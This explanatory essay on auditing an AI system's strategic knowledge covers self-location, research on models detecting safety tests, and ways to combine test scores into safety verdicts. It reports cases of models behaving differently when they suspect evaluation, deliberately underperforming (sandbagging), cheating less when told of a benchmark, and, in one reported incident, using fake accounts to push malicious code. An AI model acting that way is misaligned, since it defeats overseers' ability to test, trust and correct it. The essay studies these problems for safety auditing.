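*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates ordinary forecasts from conditional and causal ones. A conditional forecast might give the chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was improving on these questions but still behind top superforecasters.

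A causal forecast estimates how the opposition's victory would itself affect the economy, excluding any earlier economic weakness that helped the opposition win. One possible way to make such a forecast is to ask an AI system for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances, then compare those that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to work through but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

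Finding leverage points requires predicting the effects of actions, which makes it the hardest of the four components to score. Testers can check survey predictions and maps of who goes to whom for advice against people's own reports, but they cannot observe what an action not taken would have achieved.

The persuasion experiments avoid this problem by using averages. Each participant either had the conversation or didn't, but with thousands of people assigned at random, the difference between groups is a fair estimate of the average effect. An auditor who wants to know about one request in one office can't use this method because there are no such groups to compare.

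Simulators can also help with this problem, as with the simulated council. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can replay a saved position with one thing changed. The board game Diplomacy and simulated companies can serve the same purpose, though studies that use them usually require a model to carry out its plan as well as make one.

In a simulated office, a tester could score a model by the effect of its chosen action as a share of the best available effect, which is more informative than marking every choice but the best one wrong. If the aim is to spread an idea and *p* is 0.5, the best choice is the administrator, with an expected spread of 3.5. Choosing the head gives 3.1, which scores 89%, and choosing the deputy scores 29%.

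But the simulator's designers have to choose *p*. At 0.5 the correct answer is the administrator, and at 0.9 it is the head. A model that always names the head would be wrong in one simulation and right in the other without having learned anything. If the designers misjudged how reliably people in real offices pass messages on, the test could give poor judgment a high score. Testers can reduce this problem by varying *p*, letting the model see how often messages get through, and checking whether its choice changes accordingly. That would test whether the model can find leverage in the simulated office, but *p* in a real office would still be unknown.

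With real people, testers could average over many small groups. Suppose 200 volunteer clubs agree to take part in a test with a harmless aim, such as getting members to fill in a survey. The model reads each club's messages and names the person who should send the request. That person sends it in half the clubs, chosen at random, and the club's chair sends it in the rest. The difference in response rates would measure the model's gain over following the organization chart. But this would be an average for low-stakes requests in clubs, and it might not apply to the battery laboratory, whose one safety officer may be nothing like a club's chair.

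## Knowing one's own situation

A system on the battery laboratory's server might predict the safety officer's behavior well, have an accurate map of the office and know whom to approach, but plan badly because it did not realize that a memo about "the old scheduling assistant" was about itself. This realization is called self-location, and philosophers explained why it is a separate kind of knowledge decades before language models existed.

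### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He wanted to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he could not catch up. Eventually he realized the torn sack was in his own cart.

Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. If he had seen himself in a mirror and mistaken the reflection for someone else, he might also have believed that the man in the mirror was making a mess. Neither belief would have made him check his own cart, and only the belief "I am making a mess" explains why he did. Perry argued that no description of the shopper, however complete, could replace "I" in explaining what he did, because he could accept the description without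 noticing that it fitted him.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows this about both gods, but neither knows which one it is. Since they have no facts about the world left to learn, Lewis concluded that having a belief means placing oneself in the world as well as describing it. Philosophers now often write a possible situation as a triple (*w*, *i*, *t*), where *w* is a complete description of the world, *i* is an individual in it and *t* is a time. Ordinary facts narrow down *w*, and locating oneself also requires narrowing down *i* and *t*.

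The same applies to a language model. Suppose the laboratory's company runs four models, and each has read an inventory that describes all four in full. A model with no other evidence should give each entry a 25% chance of being its own. Studying the inventory more closely would not help, because all four would learn the same things from it.

Evidence that differs between the models does help a model work out which one it is. Suppose furnace requests make up 90% of the scheduling model's messages and 10% of the messages to each of the three others. After one furnace request, the chance of being the scheduling model is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 75%. After a second, independent request, it is about 96%.

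If a company removes every document about AI from a system's training data to keep it ignorant of its situation, the system can still learn about that situation from the messages it receives. A materials model might notice that whenever it recommends a temperature, that temperature appears in the furnace log the next day. It could conclude that it is the source of the recommendations without having read about language models, much as Perry could have worked out that he was the one spilling sugar because the trail was thickest where he had already walked. Somebody might also tell it. Filtering can still remove a lot of useful background, such as how laboratories usually test models, but it cannot guarantee that a system with good general reasoning will fail to work out its situation.

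### Five things to test

A system may know some things about its situation and not others, so it makes sense to divide self-location further.

| Part | Question for the battery laboratory's system | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which of the systems in this memo are you? | The company's records |
| Abilities and limits | Which of these problems will you solve? | The system's results |
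| Stage | Is this training, a test or real use? | The tester |
| Time | What is today's date? | A calendar |
| Other party | Is this message from a technician, an auditor or a program? | The message log |

These questions have definite answers, which makes this component easier to score than leverage points. But a tester has to decide how specific an answer should be. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A model that could name its developer and version might still be unable to tell which product it was. Many copies of a model can also run at once, so "which one are you?" could mean which copy.

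To test whether a system knows its abilities and limits, the tester can ask it to estimate its chance of solving each problem before trying it, then calculate a Brier score from the estimates. If the system solves 70 out of 100 problems, giving every problem a 70% chance would score 0.21. A score below 0.21 shows that the system can tell which problems it will find difficult, but those may just be the problems that every system finds difficult. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter comparison, training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, at least on simple tasks.

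A test of whether a model can work out the current date needs a similar baseline. Developers usually release a model months after its training data ends, so a model that assumes no time has passed will guess a date months too early. The tester can supply undated emails with indirect clues, such as a reference to last week's election, and measure how much closer the model gets to the correct date than this baseline.

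Ignorance of these matters isn't always safer. A materials model needs to know its limits to warn a technician that a result may be wrong, and it needs the date to plan a week of furnace runs. Mistakes about the other party can be dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a security incident during a British government test and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. A company would therefore probably not want its model to score zero on all five parts. Stage is the part that most concerns an auditor.

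### Tests without a reminder

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave a partly overlapping definition of situational awareness. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like itself, can recognize which of these stages it is in, and has self-locating knowledge of both, meaning that it knows the information applies to itself. They illustrate self-locating knowledge with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

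The models of the time probably did not meet the definition, so Berglund and colleagues tested a simpler ability that they thought was necessary to meet it. They called this ability out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from training that the prompt does not repeat. Without it, a model undergoing a safety test could not recall a paper about that test and act on what the paper described.

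Researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answered in German, for example, and Aardvark replied to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers. The model then received 100 questions for each chatbot, with a prompt that named the chatbot but not its task. To succeed as Pangolin, it had to give a German answer to an English question about the weather.

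GPT-3 succeeded in 2% of cases before this training. Training on 300 copies of each description raised accuracy to 6% at most, which the researchers attributed to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only a fictitious company, so the model had to combine a document about who made the chatbot with another about what it did, and the best model was accurate 9% of the time.

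Larger models did better. Even the smallest could learn to state what a chatbot did, but they were much worse at behaving that way themselves. This gap resembles the one between stating what Mary knows about the mouldy crisps and predicting what she will do. When two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of the chatbots, GPT-3 learned to favour the more reliable source. If one source was right three-quarters of the time, the model's answers agreed with it in 92% of cases.

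Another experiment tested whether such descriptions could affect later training. The researchers rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews, but gave a reward about ten times larger for writing in German. The prompt did not mention German. A model trained on the Pangolin descriptions soon answered in German 88% of the time, while one trained without them never discovered the larger reward.

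These models are old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones. The prompt also names the chatbot or its maker, so the experiments don't test the most important step in self-location, which is discovering which chatbot the model is. This is like telling Perry whose sack was leaking and then watching whether he cleaned up. Berglund and colleagues say that scores near 100% would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness.

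If a model can act on a fact only after reading it in many different wordings, removing most documents about AI testing from its training data might do some good even if a few remain. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used small artificial data sets, and models now learn from far more varied text.

Later work went in the other direction and tested whether models could describe behaviour they had learned. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles or writing insecure computer code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe themselves as fond of risk or report that their code was insecure. Filtering out every description of a system would not stop it from learning about itself like this, because the information is in the behaviour that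 the developers wanted to teach. However, a model could report that it likes risk without knowing its stage, such as whether it was being tested.

### Test awareness in late 2026

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described signs of it in 1% to 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6% for a later experimental model. Test awareness is now common. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reported that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, had found it in several Chinese models, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 60%.

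The most recent results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In Anthropic's automated audits, test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in the model's safety report, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, which requires evidence that connects the awareness to something the model decided or did.

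The 43% figure excludes transcripts in which the model considered that it might be under test but did not act on it, so comparisons with other studies are risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but that was the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be under test. The rise from 32% to 43% is better evidence of a trend because Anthropic reported both figures on the same scale.

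### What a suspicion is worth

A model that suspects a test in nearly every test might also suspect one in nearly every real conversation, in which case it could not tell them apart. To know whether a model can recognize tests, one needs to know how often it suspects a test in each setting and what share of its interactions are tests.

Suppose a model flags 90% of tests as tests and also flags 10% of real uses. In 10,000 interactions, the results would be:

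| Share that are tests | Tests flagged | Real uses flagged | Chance that a flagged interaction is a test | Chance that an unflagged interaction is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8.3% | 0.1% |

The model is equally good at detecting tests in both rows. A flag multiplies the odds of a test by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If half of all interactions are tests, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1. If 1% are tests, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so a flag is wrong about eleven times out of twelve. An experiment with equal numbers of tests and real conversations can therefore make a model's suspicions look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

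Test awareness could still do harm, even though a system that acted on its flags would usually be mistaken in the lower row. The relevant share is the share of tests among interactions of the same kind. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that awareness in Mythos Preview rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. Few users threaten to shut down a model and then watch what it does, but safety testers do so routinely. If tests make up 80% of such situations, the same flag would be right about 97% of the time, making it most reliable in the tests that matter most for safety.

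### How test awareness changes other scores

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model that recognizes a test could distort the result. It could perform below its ability on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or it could appear safer and more cooperative than it is. Hobbhahn describes evidence of the second. A model showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they added that awareness.

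A small experiment on Fable 5.2 gives similar evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

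OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a distortion in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the test's true objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false objective lowered the rate.

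These findings may be compatible. The sentence that peralice added announced a test and also stated that the test measured behaviour. Fable 5.2 may have responded to the second piece of information, as the OpenAI models responded to a stated objective. If so, a tester needs to find out both whether a model knows it is being tested and what it thinks the test is measuring, because a wrong guess can make a well-behaved model look careless.

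No standard correction can remove these distortions, because their size and direction vary with the model and the test. Anthropic's 43% does not help, because it measures how often awareness shaped a choice, and as cheema complains, the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Even the direction can be in dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the security incident because they were better trained or because they realized they were being evaluated.

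### A component that affects the rest

A system that is good at self-location can recognize when it is being tested and change its answers, which can make every test unreliable, including tests of self-location. Poor prediction of individuals, by contrast, does not make a test of organizational mapping unreliable. Deliberately low scores are an especially serious problem for a domain-restricted system, because they are easy to produce and are the result its developer hopes for.

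Suppose a system answers four-option questions about how technicians will behave. It would get 80% right if it did its best, but it recognizes 90% of the questions as part of a test and answers those at random. In general:

observed accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

Here *r* is the share of questions that the system recognizes as a test, *a* is its accuracy when it does its best, and *b* is its accuracy on the questions it recognizes. In this case the result is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 25%, or 30.5%. A system that knew almost nothing about technicians could get the same score. The auditor cannot work out three unknowns from one score. Reminders help when a model has an ability but fails to apply it, but they would not reveal an ability that a model was deliberately withholding.

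Measuring *r* separately would help, but a test of self-location has the same weakness, because a system that can recognize tests could recognize this one too and answer as if it didn't know where it was. High scores are more trustworthy than low ones, since a system can hardly give a long series of correct answers about its identity, the date and the stage without having the ability. An auditor can therefore show that self-location is present much more easily than that it is absent.

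The company might reply that its materials model would have no motive to hide anything. To underperform deliberately, a system must recognize the test, know which result would count as passing, have some reason to want that result, and be able to change its answers accordingly. A narrow model may well have no goals of its own, and so no such reason. But this reply depends on a judgment about what the system wants, which the company had tried to avoid by arguing from the system's ignorance. The reply also does not cover the distortion that Hsu and Arnesen found, since a model can misread the purpose of a test without wanting to hide anything.

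Evidence that does not depend on the system's answers would be more useful. Anthropic's audits look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal states, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. Neither method is complete. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects test awareness to become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models should be better at concealing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

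An auditor at the battery laboratory should therefore test self-location before the other components. If the materials model can tell tests from real use, its low scores on predicting the safety officer or mapping the office are not good evidence of ignorance. If it appears unable to, those scores are somewhat better evidence, especially if its internal states and its record in real use support the same conclusion.

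## Combining component scores into one verdict

An auditor who has tested all four components must turn four scores into one verdict, because the battery laboratory will either install the system or not. The formula for doing this is called an aggregation rule. Two auditors with the same scores can reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules, because some rules let strength in one component make up for weakness in another and others do not.

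### Four rules and two systems

Two hypothetical systems have ability scores from 0 (least able) to 1 (most able). System A scores 0.9 on predicting individuals, mapping organizations and finding leverage points, but 0.1 on self-location. System B scores 0.7 on all four.

| Rule | System A | System B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | Strength in one component fully makes up for an equal weakness in another |
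| Product | 0.073 | 0.240 | A weakness in one component reduces the value of all the others |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | Strength elsewhere never makes up for the weakest component |
| Threshold of 0.5 on each | Reached on 3 | Reached on 4 | Only reaching the threshold matters |

A and B have the same average score, but B looks more than three times as dangerous as A when the component scores are multiplied, and seven times as dangerous when only the lowest score is used.

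With thresholds, the auditor must also decide how many scores have to be below the threshold for a system to pass. If every harmful plan requires all four abilities, one score below the threshold is enough, and A passes. If any one ability is dangerous by itself, all four scores must be below the threshold, and A fails. B fails in both cases. Thresholds are easy to explain, but a threshold of 0.5 treats a score of 0.51 like a perfect score and a score of 0.49 like a zero.

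*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compensatory tasks, where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, from bottlenecked tasks, where it cannot. Someone who forgets appointments can compensate by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning does not help a person drive if they have never learned the movements. Strategic work probably involves both kinds of task. In the laboratory, a system with a poor map of the office but a good ability to read people could ask around and notice who hesitated. But a perfect map would be of little use to a system that had no idea how anyone would respond.

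Rules between the average and the minimum are therefore worth considering. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arranges them in one family, the generalized means:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the component scores, and *p* controls how far strengths offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to −∞ it approaches the lowest score. For system A these four rules give 0.70, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.10. System B gets 0.70 every time because its scores are equal.

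Unlike the plain product, the geometric mean gives a system that scores the same on every component that same score overall. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, uses the geometric mean partly for this reason. The plain product turns B's four scores of 0.7 into 0.240, and adding a fifth component at 0.7 would lower the result to 0.168, although B would be no less able.

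Fourati applied the family to ten published ability scores for GPT-5, a 2025 model. The average was 58% and the geometric mean 16%, mainly because the model scored zero on storing long-term memories. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. A number ten thousand times larger would have raised the result from 16% to about 40%. System A's product is less sensitive, but it still changes sharply with the lowest score. If the system's true self-location score were 0.2 instead of 0.1, its product would double, while its average would rise only from 0.70 to 0.725. The product therefore depends most on the lowest score, which is also the one an auditor can trust least if the system recognizes tests.

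Fourati treats rules with a low *p* as stricter because they make it harder to claim that a system has general intelligence. But the same rules make it easier to claim that a system is harmless, so a safety auditor would consider them lenient. A company that wanted approval for system A would choose the minimum.

### What the numbers have to mean

All of these rules assume that the component scores are comparable. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a gain of 0.05 can mean different things on two scores even when both run from 0 to 1. Among the measures for the four components, for example, random guessing earned a normalized accuracy of about 0.33 on survey answers, a blank map of an office earns zero, and the worst choice in the seven-person office still achieved 29% of the best available effect. A tester can subtract the score for guessing and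 rescale, which would turn the interview-based agents' 0.85 into 0.78. But nobody knows whether a gain of 0.1 in predicting individuals gives a system as much influence as a gain of 0.1 in mapping.

The verdict also depends on how finely the tester divides the components. If a tester counted the five parts of self-location separately, and A scored 0.1 on each, A's average would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. Weights can correct for this, but someone has to choose them. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to pick the five mental abilities that mattered most for each of their main tasks and divide 100 points among them. A tester could ask experienced negotiators or office managers to do the same for the components of strategic knowledge. The answers would show how important each component is, but not how much of it a system needs to succeed.

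Each component score is usually an average too. A low score on predicting individuals could mean that a system predicts everyone badly, or that it predicts one person in ten very well and the rest hardly at all. The difference matters because the laboratory has only one safety officer. Reynolds recommends that testers keep the results for individual test items so that later users can check for such differences.

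Above all, the scores are not probabilities, so A's product of 0.073 does not mean a 7.3% chance that A will outmanoeuvre somebody. Nobody has measured how often a system that scores 0.9 on a mapping test achieves its goal. Even if the four scores were probabilities, multiplying them would be correct only if each gave the chance of success at one step once the earlier steps had succeeded. The scores may not meet this condition, because the abilities may be correlated.

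Researchers who study cyberattacks are trying to connect test scores to real probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each type of attack with four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the harm a successful attack causes. Experts estimate how these factors would change if an AI system reached a given benchmark score. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the method starts from historical data and takes its list of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the approach as a minimum viable product. Strategic knowledge has no comparable catalogue of steps, and no record of how often people with a given test score get what they want.

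### When someone else supplies the missing component

All the rules so far assume that the system works alone, but Shevlane and colleagues note that people or other AI systems can sometimes supply what it lacks. Suppose a user tells each system which system it is, where it is running and what is happening around it, so that we can set its self-location score to 1. A's product then rises from 0.073 to 0.729 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and B's from 0.240 to 0.343 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which makes A the more dangerous system even though it was the safer one when both worked alone.

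Help that raised A's self-location score only to 0.33 would bring the product of A's scores up to the 0.240 that B reaches without help. The helper may not intend any harm. A technician who explains to the system how the laboratory is organized may only be trying to get better schedules from it.

Some components are easier than others to supply to a system that lacks them. A few sentences can cover much of self-location, and a staff directory covers formal structure. Published algorithms can find leverage points, given the map and the probabilities. Good predictions of how a particular safety officer will behave are probably harder to supply, because they may require someone who knows the officer. A low score therefore provides more safety on components that are harder to supply, and no formula that uses only the four scores can account for this.

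Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has harmful aims. An auditor can apply the same caution on a smaller scale by recalculating the verdict as if the system had outside help with its weakest component. Under the product rule, this means multiplying only the three highest scores. If the laboratory will connect the system to another AI system, the auditor should also test the two together.

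### The inability argument

System A's low score on self-location might still support an inability argument, which is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that every path to the harm requires. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers' early safety cases will rely on inability arguments.

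The best model for combining scores into one verdict comes from work on technical hazards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a system does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The argument starts with specific dangers, such as a system that lets someone without technical training attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers cannot try this on a real power station, so they measure the ability indirectly with proxy tasks, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Experiments with people at different skill levels help set the threshold, and testers then measure the system's performance in several ways, both with and without human help.

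For the battery laboratory, an argument of this kind might run as follows:

1. Every way for the system to get its way against the staff requires a certain component.
2. A system with enough of that component would score above a certain threshold on the test.
3. The system scored below the threshold, although the testers did their best to bring out its ability.
4. Nobody will supply the component, and the system will not learn it in use.
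5. The system therefore cannot get its way against the staff.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. But the component may not be necessary, the test may have missed it, or the system might be able to obtain it later.

*Is the component necessary?* Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest ways of causing harm. They reason that a system that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. But ways of gaining influence are difficult to rank from easiest to hardest. Models in the persuasion experiments needed little information about their listeners, so predicting individuals may not be necessary for every kind of influence.

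The minimum of all four scores is the right rule only if every plan requires all four components. Suppose one plan for getting furnace time requires all four, while another requires only mapping and leverage. If a plan is only as good as the weakest component it uses, A scores 0.1 on the first plan and 0.9 on the second. A can use the second plan, so its effective score is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for B. Engineers keep track of such alternatives with fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes work on adapting fault trees to AI.

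Nobody can list every plan in advance. The cyber template therefore separates familiar attacks, which testers can list, from new kinds, for which the developer promises to monitor the system and take it offline if necessary. In an office, most ways to get around a safety officer would probably fall into the second group.

To avoid missing an ability the system has, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, adding tools and training the system on relevant examples until further effort brings little gain. They also warn that testers may have an incentive to choose tasks the system does badly on. Combined scores, they add, may miss abilities that appear only when skills interact.

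A failed test also proves less if the system was already likely to have the ability. Suppose a system that has the ability fails the test 10% of the time, and a system that lacks it fails 95% of the time. If the auditor initially thought the ability as likely as not, a failure would reduce its probability to about 10%. But if the company's materials model was built from a general language model, as MatVerse was, the auditor might start at 90%, and the same failure would reduce the probability only to about 49%.

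The argument can also fail if its premises use the same term for different things, which Reynolds shows can prevent two well-supported claims from combining. For example, the first premise might use "mapping" to mean the ability to find out who really decides, while the test measures how well a system reconstructs who asks whom for advice. A system could fail that test and still find the decision-maker by sending a request and seeing who replies.

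A system that lacks a component ability could obtain it later. Other people could help it, a system in the laboratory could learn from its messages, and the developer could update the model or connect it to new tools. The developer can set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for later improvement, and can promise to revise the argument when circumstances change. Neither measure helps much once anyone can download the model, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

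Suppose an auditor trains a materials model on office emails for a week to bring out any hidden ability to judge colleagues. If the model then judges them well, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. The difference hardly matters to the laboratory, since a system that can learn this quickly from emails may do so in ordinary use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that inability arguments are unlikely to remain the main kind of safety argument, because increasingly capable systems will eventually cross the thresholds. Domain restriction is an attempt to keep systems below the threshold in one area.

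### Several conditions at once

In an essay for the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists conditions that must all hold before an AI system would seek power in the standard way that worries safety researchers. The system must be able to make plans, act on them and carry them through. It must consider plans for gaining power, which requires an adequate understanding of its situation. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful, and seeking power must look better to it than the alternatives.

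Because all the conditions must hold, developers can reduce the risk by removing any one of them. This resembles the minimum rule. It also gives some support to domain restriction, since a system that never considers seeking power fails one of the conditions. Carlsmith thinks that systems without the relevant awareness could still do much useful intellectual work. But the conditions apply only to the standard case. A user with harmful aims could supply the goals and the plan, and use the system only to predict the safety officer's replies. Carlsmith also expects developers to build systems that meet most of the planning and goal conditions anyway, because meeting them makes systems better at long tasks.

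Strategic knowledge also affects the last condition by degrees. Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company and gives herself a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she knew exactly who checked the payments and when, her chance might be 90%, and the theft would be more tempting. Reducing a system's strategic knowledge can therefore make it safer even if the score never falls below a threshold. A graded score would show that improvement, unlike a single pass mark.

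### Formulas against expert judgment

Instead of using a formula, the auditor could read the four test reports and form an overall impression, as hiring committees do with applicants. Psychologists have compared the two methods for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. A sociologist made predictions by counting how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

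By 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed the subject, about 20 studies had compared experts' judgments with a formula's, and the formula had done at least as well in essentially all of them. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies. Formulas did clearly better in 64 of them, experts did clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64, even though the experts often had more information. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

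The formulas can be very simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports an attempt to predict how professors would rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, although that figure covers only 23 students. An equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and the college's selectivity correlated 0.48 with the professors' ratings.

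Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the same doctors had recorded did.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined results from 25 groups of workers and students in 17 studies. The table gives validities, which are correlations between predictions and later outcomes.

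| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations concerned. On two of the five outcomes, the formula's advantage disappeared when the researchers used their most cautious estimate of how well it would work on new people, but the experts did not outperform it on any of the five.

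This research supports adding up the component scores. A fixed sum uses the same weights for every system, so an auditor who likes a company's founders cannot give self-location less weight when judging its system. The studies also suggest that complicated formulas gain little. When Grove and Meehl excluded one unusually large study, formulas in which one factor changed the effect of another were only about two percentage points more accurate than those without such interactions. Dawes recommends equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people know whether each factor predicts a higher or lower outcome.

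The auditor's overall impression can be included in the combined score. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the judge scores that impression on the same scale as the tests and adds it to the sum. This generally does not reduce accuracy unless the impression gets a large weight.

### Rare outcomes and opponents

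Simple sums of scores work for job applicants but may not work for AI systems. Dawes says they work where a higher score on each factor predicts a higher outcome, whatever the other scores are. Self-location may not meet this condition. A system with little other strategic knowledge can be safer if it knows its own limits, but the same knowledge could make a skilled manipulator more dangerous.

Sums also work well partly because ordinary candidates tend to have fairly balanced scores. If one system scores 0.5 on everything and another 0.7, the average, the product and the minimum all rank them in the same order. The three rules differ in how they rank uneven systems such as A, and a domain-restricted system is uneven by design. The success of sums with ordinary candidates is therefore weak evidence that they suit uneven systems, where the choice of rule matters most.

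A validity of 0.44 means that the formula explains about 19% of the variation in job performance. That is valuable to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because the improvement adds up over many decisions. The laboratory has only one system, though, and a single serious failure might outweigh years of good service. There is also no record of which past systems manipulated their operators, so no one could check a formula against it.

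Employees also seldom try to defeat the formula that selected them. The older studies include parole violations and violence, so not all their subjects were cooperative. One objection to formulas is that circumstances change, and Kuncel and colleagues answer it partly by noting that the main demands of jobs have stayed stable for decades. A capable AI system in conflict with its overseers, however, could change its methods within a day.

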